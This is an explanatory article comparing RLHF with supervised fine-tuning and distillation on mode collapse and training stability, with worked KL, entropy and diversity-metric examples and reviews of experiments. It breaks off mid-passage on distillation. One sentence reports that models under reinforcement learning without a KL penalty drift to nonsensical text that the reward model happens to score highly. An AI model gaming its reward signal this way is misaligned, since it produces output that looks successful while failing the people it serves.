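# Mode collapse and stability: reinforcement learning from human feedback compared with supervised fine-tuning and distillation

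## Two ways to train a model further, and three meanings of stability

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token across a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares a base model with a further-trained version on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, produces Bush's name and the dates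 of his two terms, then stops.

Developers call this further training post-training, and the two main methods are imitation and reward. In imitation, the developer supplies example outputs, and training makes them more probable. In reward, the model produces its own outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Experiments partly support and partly contradict the common view that imitation preserves the variety in its data and trains steadily, while reward narrows a model to a few outputs and can make a training run fail. Much depends on how "variety" and "steadily" are defined.

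Researchers call the model being trained the policy. For each prompt x, the policy is a probability distribution over possible outputs y, usually written π(y | x).

### Imitation: supervised fine-tuning and distillation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on a selected set of prompts with good answers. The loss for each example is the sum of −log π(token | everything before it). A token to which the policy gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so training pushes hardest on tokens to which the policy gave low probability. According to Lambert, SFT datasets have grown from about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe later models built on, to about a million for Tülu 3.

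In distillation, another model, the teacher, replaces the human author. In the simplest form, the teacher writes answers and the student model does SFT on them. A lot of ordinary SFT is distillation in this sense. The Tülu 3 examples, for instance, came largely from stronger models such as GPT-4o. A richer form also passes on the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives 60% to "cat" and 30% to "dog", the student trains towards both numbers instead of towards whichever word the teacher picked. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher rates each token. Like reinforcement learning, this trains the model on its own outputs rather than on a fixed body of text.

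### Reward: reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three parts: feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For a chatbot, it normally starts from a model that has already been through SFT. People mark which of two outputs they prefer. A reward model, usually a modified copy of the language model, then learns to predict those preferences and gives any output a single score. Finally, the policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards the kinds of answer that scored well. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy.

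The policy does not chase reward alone. The standard objective is

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( policy || reference model )

where r is the reward model's score and the average runs over outputs that the policy itself has produced. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting point, and KL, defined below, measures how far the policy has moved from it. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began; a small β leaves it freer to pursue reward. The penalty is there for a reason: without it, Casper and colleagues note, language models under reinforcement learning often end up producing nonsensical text that the reward model happens to score highly.

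Two methods related to RLHF appear repeatedly in the experiments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

Lambert contrasts SFT, which updates the policy per token towards one particular text, with RLHF, which evaluates a whole response and can also mark it as one to avoid. An SFT example carries no information about how bad the alternatives would have been, while a reward carries none about how often a good answer should appear, which matters for variety.

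### Entropy, and the two directions of KL divergence

Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is zero when one output is certain and log n when n outputs are equally likely. Raising e to the power of the entropy converts it back into a count. For example, four equally likely answers have an entropy of 1.39, and e to the 1.39 is about 4.

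KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two distributions:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

KL(p || q) is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q generally changes its value, because the average is taken over p only. Below, one distribution is a target and the other is the policy. Forward KL, KL(target || policy), averages over the target's outputs, so it is large when the policy misses outputs the target produces. Reverse KL, KL(policy || target), averages over the policy's outputs, so it is large when the policy produces outputs the target does not.

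A toy case shows how much the direction can matter. Suppose the prompt is "Suggest a pet" and the target gives 49% to a cat, 49% to a dog and 2% to nonsense. Compare a policy that has all but settled on cats with one that spreads its probability evenly:

| Policy (cat / dog / nonsense) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 98% / 1% / 1% | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The even policy is a much better fit than the cat policy under forward KL, even though a third of the even policy's output is nonsense. Under reverse KL, the cat policy is a slightly better fit, even though it has almost stopped producing dogs.

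SFT corresponds to forward KL. Its loss is the cross-entropy between the data and the policy, which equals the entropy of the data plus KL(data || policy). Training cannot change the entropy of the data, so lowering the loss lowers the forward KL by the same amount. The KL-penalised RLHF objective corresponds to reverse KL. Both Lambert and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) show that maximising this objective is equivalent to minimising KL(policy || target), where the reference model, the reward and β determine the target distribution.

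### Fitting a target with two peaks

Textbooks call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution or, more loosely, one kind of output. The names come from the problem of fitting a single Gaussian, or bell curve, to a target with two peaks. Suppose the peaks are equal, at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A Gaussian has only a centre and a width to adjust, so it cannot have two peaks and cannot match the target exactly.

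A narrow curve that sits on the right-hand peak and misses the left has a reverse KL of 0.69, which is log 2, because it covers only half of the target. Its forward KL is about 35, because half of the target's outputs fall where the curve has almost no probability. A wide curve centred at zero, with a standard deviation of about 3, has a forward KL of only 1.1. Its reverse KL is about 5.8, because much of its probability lies in the gap between the peaks, where the target has almost none. Minimising reverse KL therefore puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it across both peaks and the gap.

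GX-Chen and colleagues ran this fit in both directions and got the two familiar results. They then repeated it with a categorical distribution, which has a separate adjustable probability for each slot along the line, and both directions ended up close to the two-peaked target. KL in either direction reaches zero only when the two distributions match, and a categorical distribution can match this target. The Gaussian couldn't, so the direction of KL determined which bad fit it produced.

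A language model is much more like a categorical distribution than a Gaussian. It can put half its probability on cats and half on dogs without putting any on creatures in between. So the usual explanation of mode collapse, that RLHF uses reverse KL and reverse KL is mode-seeking, does not work as stated. If a well-optimised policy has one peak, the first thing to check is whether the target distribution also has one peak.

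This argument is about where training would end if it ran to perfection. Real runs do not, so the direction of KL can still affect what they miss. Training with reverse KL uses the policy's own samples. If the policy gives some kind of answer a probability of one in a million, a run that draws 100,000 samples has about a 90% chance of never producing it, in which case no reward can reinforce it. SFT trains the policy toward that same answer every time it appears in the data. A student too small to reproduce everything its teacher does is also, to some degree, in the same position as the Gaussian.

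### The common view in 2023

The opinion that these experiments test took its familiar form before most of them were run. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on using language models safely as predictors, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues write that mode collapse happens when a model under reinforcement learning finds one high-reward policy and gets stuck there, failing to explore others that may be just as good. They treat SFT as essentially continuous with pre-training and expect few surprises from it.

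Their explanation is the KL argument. Pre-training loss tracks KL(human || model), which rewards a model for giving probability to everything people write, even if it also produces some output that no person would write. They suggest that RLHF tracks KL(model || human), which rewards a model for producing only what people would plausibly have written, even if it doesn't produce everything they would write.

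They make this claim more cautiously than those who later repeated it. The reverse-KL reading holds only if human approval measures probability under the human distribution. That is a generous reading of a preference score, because people may well approve of an answer that hardly anybody would write. They add that the two directions agree in the limit. In theory, they argue, KL-penalised reinforcement learning should converge on a sensible update of the pre-trained model, so they took the observed collapse as evidence that real runs depart from theory. They did not think collapse was clearly bad, since a model that often produces things no human would say is a poor predictor of humans.

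Casper and colleagues present this more as a finding, citing several earlier experiments to show that reinforcement learning lowers the diversity of a model's samples. They write that the switch from a supervised objective to a reward objective is plausibly part of the cause. Reward trains the policy to produce high-scoring outputs with high probability, whereas imitation trains it to produce them about as often as they appear in the data. They also allow that narrowing can help. If an assistant assigns a 90% probability to the answer being "yes", it does better to answer "probably" every time than to answer "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth. The term "mode collapse" is best reserved for the loss of outputs that were as good as the ones that remain.

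### Three things that "stable" can mean

The common view goes wrong partly because people use "stable" for at least three properties. The first is variety, meaning whether the policy still produces many kinds of output. Most complaints about mode collapse are about variety. The second is reliability, which is what engineers more often mean. A reliable training run ends with a usable model, without diverging or degenerating into gibberish, and a second run with another random seed produces roughly the same result. The third is retention, meaning whether the model can still do what it could do before the extra training.

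The surveys already separate the first two meanings. Casper and colleagues discuss mode collapse and the difficulty of optimising a policy under separate headings. Under the second, they describe deep reinforcement learning as unstable, sensitive to initialisation and hard to reproduce. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), another survey, also lists low output entropy and unstable training as separate limitations. The evidence on reliability warrants some caution because the works that Casper and colleagues cite for instability and poor reproducibility date from 2018, before RLHF was applied to language models. Lambert, writing in 2026 with considerable experience of such runs, calls reinforcement-learning losses on language models "robust, scalable, effective, and flexible", although he acknowledges that they need far more infrastructure than SFT.

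A method can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. Reward can climb smoothly for a whole PPO run while the policy converges on a single kind of answer, so an engineer watching only the reward would not notice that users get the same poem every time. SFT loss can fall just as smoothly while the model loses a skill that the new data never exercises. In the comparisons that Lambert reviews, reinforcement learning does better than SFT on retention.

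### How to measure variety

Variety can be measured per prompt or across prompts. Per-prompt variety is how much a model's outputs differ when it is given the same prompt many times. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) defines it as most later work does, by sampling a set of responses to one context, scoring the set, and averaging the scores over many contexts. Variety across prompts is how much the outputs differ when responses to different prompts are pooled. A model that gives one fixed, correct answer to each of a thousand questions has no per-prompt variety but plenty across prompts. If a model can write ten different stories for any request but gives nearly all of them the same tone and the same hopeful ending, it has per-prompt variety but little across prompts.

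Most studies score samples instead of using the seemingly natural measure, the policy's entropy, because under entropy even paraphrases count as different outputs. Calculating entropy also requires access to the model's probabilities, and the entropy over whole responses has to be estimated in practice.

The simplest score is distinct n-grams, which is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of outputs divided by the total number. It measures wording, so replies that all mean the same thing can score almost as high as replies with several meanings. In an example from Tevet and Berant, somebody asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. One set of five replies has several meanings and includes "Nothing, really", "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?". The other set includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful", and its remaining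 two replies mean much the same. The first set has 22 different words out of 25, a single-word score of 0.88, and the second has 16 out of 20, a score of 0.80.

The result holds beyond that one example. Tevet and Berant had crowdworkers write sets of responses with either high or low variety of content, and encouraged them to vary the wording in both. N-gram scores were poor at distinguishing the two kinds of set. Scores from neural models of sentence similarity did better, and human judges did much better than any automatic score. Tevet and Berant also found that sampling temperature, the setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities when it generates text, mostly changes wording rather than meaning. They used models from the GPT-2 generation, so the size of these effects may have changed. However, *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) also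 reports low agreement between wording-based and meaning-based scores, and finds the meaning-based ones more reliable.

Embedding distance is the usual meaning-based score. An embedding model turns each output into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the score is the average distance over all pairs of outputs. Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that this average becomes less sensitive to changes in variety as variety grows. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average is about 0.5 with two equally common and completely different kinds of output, 0.75 with four, 0.875 with eight, and 0.99 with a hundred, so a fall from a hundred kinds to eight lowers it by only about 0.115.

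Their alternative is meant to read as an effective number of different outputs. Take n outputs and fill an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The eigenvalues λ of K/n are non-negative and sum to one, so one can treat them as probabilities and take their entropy. The Vendi score is

VS = exp( −Σ λ log λ )

The score runs from 1, when all the outputs are the same, to n, when no two have anything in common. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy of such measures, describes it the same way. Four replies, of which three mean the same and one is unrelated, give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of about 1.75. The score depends entirely on how similarity is measured. For the five dull replies about the first 20 minutes, a good measure of similarity in meaning would give a score near 1, and one based on shared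 words would give a score near 5.

None of these scores measures quality, so a set of random sentences can score as very diverse. Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing their score with a measure of quality, and the 2025 study of commonsense generation ends with the same warning. This matters when comparing training methods because a base model's rambling counts as diversity, and some of the drop in diversity after post-training comes from the model rambling less.

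For tasks with a checkable answer, pass@k accounts for quality directly, because it is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while another has a 20% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, the first model scores 50% and the second 20%. With ten attempts, the first still scores 50%, but the second reaches 89%. A gap that closes or reverses as k grows suggests that one model has become more accurate on the first try by losing other routes to a solution. However, a high pass@k is not strong evidence of variety, because a model that solves every problem by the same method on every attempt also gets a perfect score.

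## Supervised fine-tuning: why imitation keeps the spread of its data, tested on survey answers and programs

SFT trains a policy π to imitate p, the distribution of answers that a source gives to a prompt, but the developer has only a sample from p, such as a few thousand survey answers. Lowering the SFT loss lowers the forward KL, KL(p || π), so with unlimited data the policy with the lowest loss is p itself, with every answer as common as it is in the source. With limited data, the policy with the lowest loss is the one that best copies the sample. Much of the disagreement between the experiments below comes from the difference between the sample and its source.

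### One training step on four answers

For each possible answer, the network produces a score called a logit, z, and it converts the logits into probabilities by π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). If a training example has answer k, its loss is −z_k + log Σ exp(z_j). The derivative with respect to z_i is π_i, minus 1 if i is the answer in the example. Averaging over the data turns those ones into frequencies:

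gradient on logit i = π_i − p_i

Training changes each logit in proportion to p_i − π_i, so logits rise for answers the policy gives too rarely and fall for answers it gives too often.

Suppose a prompt has four good answers, which make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its answers in the data. The policy initially gives the first answer 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. The last row of the table shows the policy after one step with a learning rate of 1.

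| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Policy before | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Change in logit | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Policy after | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The forward KL falls from 0.24 to 0.12 nats (the unit of entropy and KL when logarithms are natural). Answer D becomes slightly more probable although its logit has not moved, because the probabilities must sum to one. Repeated steps bring the policy to the data's proportions, where every p_i − π_i is zero and training stops.

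This process is stable for several reasons. The data are fixed, so the target does not change as the policy does. The loss is convex in the logits, since −z_k is linear and log Σ exp(z_j) is convex, so a run cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. No logit's gradient exceeds 1 in magnitude. The policy also does not have to produce an answer to learn it. Even if it almost never gave D, the logit of D would still rise by about 0.1 times the learning rate at each step.

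The guarantee covers only the logits for a single prompt. A real network computes the logits for every prompt from one shared set of weights, so a step that improves the fit on one prompt can worsen it on another. The loss is also not convex in those weights.

### Counting how often two answers match

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether SFT really gives a model the variety of its data. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

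C(p) = Σ p(y)²

One divided by the collision probability C gives an effective number of answers. In the example above, the data have a C of 0.30, equivalent to 3.3 equally common answers, and the starting policy has a C of 0.52, equivalent to 1.9. The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the target's, here 1.73. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people or programs it imitates. A ratio above 1 means it is less varied, which is mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied. For long outputs, which hardly ever match exactly, the average similarity of two outputs replaces the probability of a match.

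A policy trained on a random sample is itself random, so Skobelev and colleagues ask what happens on average over many runs. Let b be the average policy minus the target. Then

average C(π) − C(p) = variance + Σ b_i² + 2 Σ p_i b_i

The variance is how much the probabilities differ from run to run, summed over the answers. The variance and the squared bias can never be negative, so they can only add repetition. The last term, the alignment of the bias with the target, is positive when the bias shifts probability towards answers that are already common in the target, and negative when it shifts probability towards rare ones. If the starting policy in the example is the average of many identical runs, the variance is zero, and the squared bias of 0.14 and the alignment of 0.08 add up to the excess of 0.22. A policy that gave each answer 25% would have a squared bias of 0.05 and an alignment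 of −0.10, so it would be more varied than the data.

They also prove a limit on how wrong the variety can be:

|C(p) − C(π)| ≤ √KL(p || π)

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result by which the probabilities that two distributions give to any event differ by at most the square root of half their KL divergence. A collision depends on two independent draws, and the KL divergence between pairs of draws is twice that between single draws. The factor of two cancels the half, so the bound is the square root of the single-draw KL divergence. In the example, the gap is 0.22 and the bound is 0.49.

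The bound uses forward KL, the same quantity that SFT reduces, so a model whose forward KL from its target is low enough must have about the same variety as the target. The bound is less useful for long texts, because the KL divergence of a whole text is the sum over its tokens. Once that sum passes 1 nat, the bound is greater than 1, which any two probabilities satisfy.

### Synthetic languages

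Their first experiment uses artificial languages with exactly known probabilities. In one, the vocabulary has 1,024 tokens and the next token depends on the previous 16. They trained small GPT-style models on it from random weights, using 100 sample sizes between 32,000 and a million sequences. They did 100 runs at each size because the variance can only be seen across runs. An untrained network spreads its probability widely, and the alignment term was negative throughout. With the least data, the models were more varied than the language. At most sample sizes, though, the other two terms outweighed alignment, and the models repeated themselves too much.

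In the other language, the models first learned to favour 32 common tokens and then did SFT on the whole language. With 500 training sequences, the average collision probability was about 4.5 times the target's. Variance alone more than accounted for the excess, so separate runs had become overconfident about different tokens. Even where alignment raised the collision probability, it accounted for at most 31% of the excess.

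Skobelev and colleagues conclude that SFT has no built-in tendency towards collapse. The algebra supports this conclusion, but when limited data caused errors in these runs, the result was usually too much repetition. In both settings, more data moved the models towards the variety of the language.

### Survey answers

The second experiment replaces the artificial target with people's survey answers. Skobelev and colleagues took 376 opinion questions from the General Social Survey (GSS) and 44 from the American National Election Studies (ANES), which both poll Americans, and 53 from the World Values Survey (WVS), which covers many countries. Each prompt describes a person by traits such as age, sex, region and education, asks one question with lettered options, and requests a single letter. The human collision probability is the share of pairs of respondents in that demographic group who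 gave the same answer. The model's collision probability comes directly from the probabilities it assigns to the letters.

They tested four instruction-tuned models, meaning models that had already been through post-training as assistants, with at most 4 billion parameters each. The median collision ratios before any fine-tuning on survey data were:

| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|
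| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Three of the four models began with roughly one-third to two-thirds of the human variety. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. With all the data, up to 4.7 million examples, the medians were between 0.99 and 1.02.

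Training also brought the probabilities of individual answers closer to the survey data, which the collision ratio alone can't show, since a model could reach the right ratio while swapping the popularity of two options. The total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions identical, fell from medians of 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The collision ratio result also holds against respondents left out of both training and validation, with medians between 1.03 and 1.08 after full training.

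However, the experiment splits its data by respondent, so the models were trained on the same questions they were tested on. The experiment is good evidence that SFT can teach a model how opinion divides on a question. It does not test whether the right variety on those questions would carry over to new ones, or to an essay on the same subject.

### Programs

The third experiment is closer to open-ended writing. CodeNet, a collection of programming contest submissions, holds about 1.8 million accepted Python programs for some 3,100 problems, nearly 600 per problem. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on these programs and had each model write 32 programs per problem. To compare two programs, they parsed each into a tree of its operations, ignoring comments, formatting and variable names, and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. They divided this count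 by the total size of both trees and subtracted the result from 1 to get a similarity between 0 and 1.

Before fine-tuning, the models stood on both sides of the human level. On the problems where a comparison was possible at both stages, these were the median ratios:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 |
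| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 |

SFT made the two Qwen models less varied, which was an improvement when measured against human programs. An engineer who compared the models only with their versions from before SFT would have recorded a loss of diversity.

The evidence from programs is weaker than the evidence from surveys. The comparison covers only programs that parse as Python, and at the start only 13.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's output did, partly because its default settings made it write out its reasoning first. For gemma-2-2b-it, the move from slightly above 1 to slightly below 1 is hardly a change. The measure also doesn't account for whether a program solves the problem, so some of the variety may come from programs that don't work.

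### Mathematics: more right answers, fewer different ones

In other experiments, ordinary SFT reduced variety. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten epochs (complete passes through the data) on 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems with worked solutions. Across checkpoints, single-attempt accuracy kept improving, while the chance of at least one correct answer in 4 or 32 attempts (pass@4 and pass@32) peaked early and then declined.

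To find out why, they sampled 100 solutions to each test problem from Gemma and measured how much the solutions varied in their final answers, their sequences of arithmetic steps, and their meaning as represented by an embedding model. All three kinds of variety declined during training. The model was converging on one worked solution per problem, whether or not that solution was correct.

Pass@k can fall while average accuracy rises if success becomes more uneven across problems. A model with a 40% chance on every problem has a pass@4 of 87%. With a 95% chance on six problems in ten and 5% on the rest, it gets 59% right on the first attempt, but its pass@4 is only 67%. Dang and colleagues put this as an upper bound:

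average pass@k ≤ 1 − ( (average error)² + variance of error across problems )^(k/2)

Training lowers the average error rate and raises its variance across problems. In the paper's histograms, the problems did move towards an error rate near 0 or near 1.

Raising the sampling temperature recovered some variety but reduced accuracy. In the four-answer example, a higher temperature can flatten the starting policy to 44%, 19%, 19% and 19%, which has the right collision probability, but it can never make B more common than D because it preserves the policy's ranking of the answers, including ties. Averaging the weights of the last checkpoint with those of an early one worked better than raising the temperature. When an answer could be selected from many samples, the averaged Gemma model scored 5 to 7% higher than the last checkpoint on a set of 500 competition problems.

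The effect on pass@k was milder in a larger experiment. Dang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for five epochs on 114,000 questions in mathematics, science and coding. Variety still narrowed, but pass@16 and pass@32 kept improving, though more slowly. Since the model, the data and the number of epochs all changed at once, it is hard to attribute the difference to any one of them.

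The loss of variety can persist after SFT. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, a workshop paper from the same group and year, reports that later reinforcement learning does not restore pass@k. A developer who measured variety only at the end of post-training could easily blame reinforcement learning for a loss that SFT caused.

### Losses that protect the alternatives

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that the cross-entropy loss itself reduces diversity. Training on the sentence "I like coffee" lowers the logit of every other continuation of "I like", including "tea". If this is the only example, those logits keep falling until "coffee" has a probability of 1.

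Their replacement, called GEM, changes one term of the gradient. It moves each logit by the data minus q instead of the data minus π, where q is a sharpened copy of the policy, proportional to π^(1/β). With β = 1 this is ordinary SFT. With a smaller β, q gives more probability to the policy's most likely tokens, so training lowers the logits of less likely tokens by less. In the starting policy above, an example with answer A lowers the logits of B, C and D by 0.10 each under ordinary SFT, but by only about 0.05 under GEM with β = 0.7, the value they used. At β = 0, training lowers only the most likely token's logit, and training on an example stops as soon as the correct token is the most likely one.

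GEM is designed to produce a flatter distribution than its data. Training settles where q equals the data distribution p, which makes the model's distribution π proportional to p^β. For data split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the model's split is about 36%, 29%, 22% and 13%. This flattening would be an error with plentiful data, but with little data it helps if the answers missing from the sample are worth keeping.

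Li and colleagues tested the bet by training Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on about 61,000 chat examples. These were their results, with cross-entropy as the ordinary loss:

| Measure | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next token | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Chat win rate against GPT-4, one sample | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| Chat win rate, best of 32 samples | 47.3 | 50.4 |
| Programming problems, pass@100 | 75.5 | 82.5 |

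In chat, a reward model selected the best of the 32 samples. GEM needed about half as many samples as cross-entropy to do equally well, and single-attempt accuracy on the programming problems was nearly the same for both. GEM therefore seems to have kept useful alternatives and not just added noise. Adding an entropy bonus to the cross-entropy loss did add noise, because the bonus can outweigh the data for tokens with almost no probability. The resulting model inserted fragments of other languages and code into an answer about Atlantis.

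Ordinary SFT reduced variety less than the argument about coffee and tea might suggest. Li and colleagues compared 32 answers per question from the fine-tuned model with answers from the base model, which they prompted with five worked examples. A wording-based diversity score fell from 73.6 to 71.1 on a scale of 100, and an embedding-based score fell from 14.2 to 13.9. They acknowledge that the examples in the prompt may have slightly reduced the variety of the base model's answers.

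GEM is one of several such losses. Skobelev and colleagues mention two more from 2026: SED-SFT, which encourages entropy selectively, and TOFU, which changes the loss so that training neglects rare patterns less. Higher scores from such methods do not necessarily mean more varied writing. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* finds that stories still converge on the same emotional arcs and types of opening after training with diversity-preserving techniques.

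### Why the results differ

The survey experiment itself provides the clearest evidence that both findings can be true. Qwen3.5-2B started with a nearly perfect ratio of 0.99 on the GSS. Fine-tuning on small amounts of survey data raised the ratio to 2.22, meaning the model lost more than half its variety, and larger amounts brought it back to 0.99. An experiment limited to the small amounts would have suggested that SFT causes mode collapse.

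Skobelev and colleagues work out the effect of sample size for the simplest possible learner, a table that records how often each answer to a prompt appeared. With n sampled answers and a target whose effective number of answers is N, the expected collision ratio is

1 + (N − 1) / n

For the four-answer data, N is 3.3. The ratio is 1.02 with a hundred answers and 1.23 with ten, but it rises to 3.3 with a single answer because the table can only repeat that answer. The ratio depends on the number of answers to the prompt rather than the size of the dataset.

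SFT datasets for chat and mathematics commonly have one answer per prompt. The gradient then reaches zero only when that answer has probability 1, so the loss, although still convex, has its minimum at infinitely large logits. Unlike in a table, what a network learns from one prompt affects its answers to similar ones. Three thousand GSS examples are only about eight per question, far too few to cover all the demographic groups in the test. The models must have pooled answers from different groups, which works because the prompts for a question differ only in the description of the person. Worked solutions to different mathematics problems do not pool in this way.

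Repeating the data makes the loss of diversity worse, because each extra epoch fits the network to the same answers again. On the first pass, a network can do little more than learn what answers to similar prompts have in common. By the tenth, it may have memorised each solution, and its confidence carries over to new problems. Dang and colleagues reproduced this in a simple linear classifier with a thousand inputs. Once the classifier had separated its training examples, further training only enlarged its weights, which pushed its probabilities on test examples towards 0 or 1. Pass@k fell while single-attempt accuracy kept rising.

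The number of epochs cannot fully explain the difference, because the survey models and the chat models both trained for three. The survey models also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, here under 1% of the total, and this may have limited how much they could memorise. None of these experiments varied only the number of answers per prompt, so it is uncertain how much of the difference that number explains.

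If the data are narrow, even a model that fits them perfectly will be narrow. For example, thirty thousand rephrased problems contain fewer than thirty thousand ways of reasoning. The same problem affects SFT on the reasoning that a teacher model wrote for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and on samples selected by a reward model. More examples from the same source would not help in these cases, because the model would only copy the narrow distribution more exactly.

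## Distillation: what the student copies, and when it too becomes mode-seeking

SFT data with one answer per prompt don't directly show how common the other good answers should be. A teacher model can supply that information because it gives a probability to every possible next token. How varied the student's answers are depends on how varied the teacher's are, where the training text comes from, which direction of KL the loss uses, and how large the student is.

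### Three procedures

The simplest form of distillation is SFT on text that the teacher generates. If the teacher's answers are random samples, training lowers the forward KL, KL(teacher || student), over whole answers. In Kim and Rush's 2016 version, which *From Teacher to Student* (2025) describes, the answers instead come from beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial answers at each step and returns the most probable complete one it finds. The student then trains on one high-probability answer per prompt, so the data lacks the teacher's variety.

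Another procedure trains the student to match the teacher's token probabilities on a fixed set of text, written by people or by the teacher. At each position, the teacher computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the loss is usually the forward KL between the teacher's distribution and the student's. The developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, which is one reason students of commercial models often learn from text alone.

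In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at each position of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This addresses a weakness of training on fixed text, where the student is trained only to continue good text. In use, it must continue its own text, and an early mistake can lead to a context that training didn't cover.

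| Procedure | Who writes the text | What the teacher adds | Direction of KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's text | Teacher | Nothing further | Forward |
| Matching probabilities on fixed text | People or teacher | Probabilities at each position | Usually forward |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Probabilities at each position | Usually reverse |

On-policy distillation and reverse KL often come together because reverse KL over whole answers is an average over the student's answers. But Zucchet and Linderman (2026) emphasise in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that when KL is computed token by token, a developer can choose its direction separately from which model writes the answers. Separating these choices matters for working out which of them narrows the student's range of answers.

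### Why token probabilities give a steadier signal

Suppose the teacher gives 60% to "cat", 30% to "dog" and 10% to everything else, while the student gives 30%, 60% and 10%. With the teacher's full probabilities, the forward-KL gradient on the logit of "cat" is always 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. With one token sampled from the teacher, the gradient is −0.7 if that token is "cat" and +0.3 otherwise. The average is still −0.3, but the standard deviation is 0.49. Averaging over about 270 samples at that position would reduce the standard deviation to a tenth of the average gradient's size.

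Training on the teacher's full probabilities also removes one cause of narrowing. SFT on a single example pushes that example's probability towards 1, whereas the student's probabilities stop at the teacher's 60%, 30% and 10%, even if there is only one text for the prompt. But the student still doesn't learn from a text containing "cat" what should come after "dog".

A single reward for a whole answer carries much less information than a teacher's score for each token. Suppose a student writes a 100-token solution that goes wrong at one token, to which the student gave a probability of 50% and the teacher 0.5%. The log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's is −4.6 at that token and near zero wherever the two agree. An automatic check gives only a zero for the whole solution, so reinforcement learning has to find the bad token by comparing many solutions.

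### When the student is too small to match the teacher

A teacher might answer a question about food with "ice cream" half the time and "hot soup" the other half. If its student is too small to remember its first word when choosing its second, the student cannot give both answers without sometimes mixing them. Forward KL over the two-word answers is lowest when the student gives each word its correct overall frequency. The student then says "ice cream", "hot soup", "ice soup" and "hot cream" a quarter of the time each. Reverse KL is infinite for any student that produces "ice soup" or "hot cream", because the teacher never does, so it is lowest when the student always says "ice cream" or always says "hot soup".

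Zucchet and Linderman studied the same conflict in a small next-token predictor with a single layer of weights and a vocabulary of 64 tokens. They controlled the difficulty by changing how many contexts the student had to learn. With few contexts, the student could match the teacher, and both directions of KL gave almost the same entropy. With more contexts, the directions separated, and forward KL followed an exact rule:

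student entropy = teacher entropy + KL(teacher || student)

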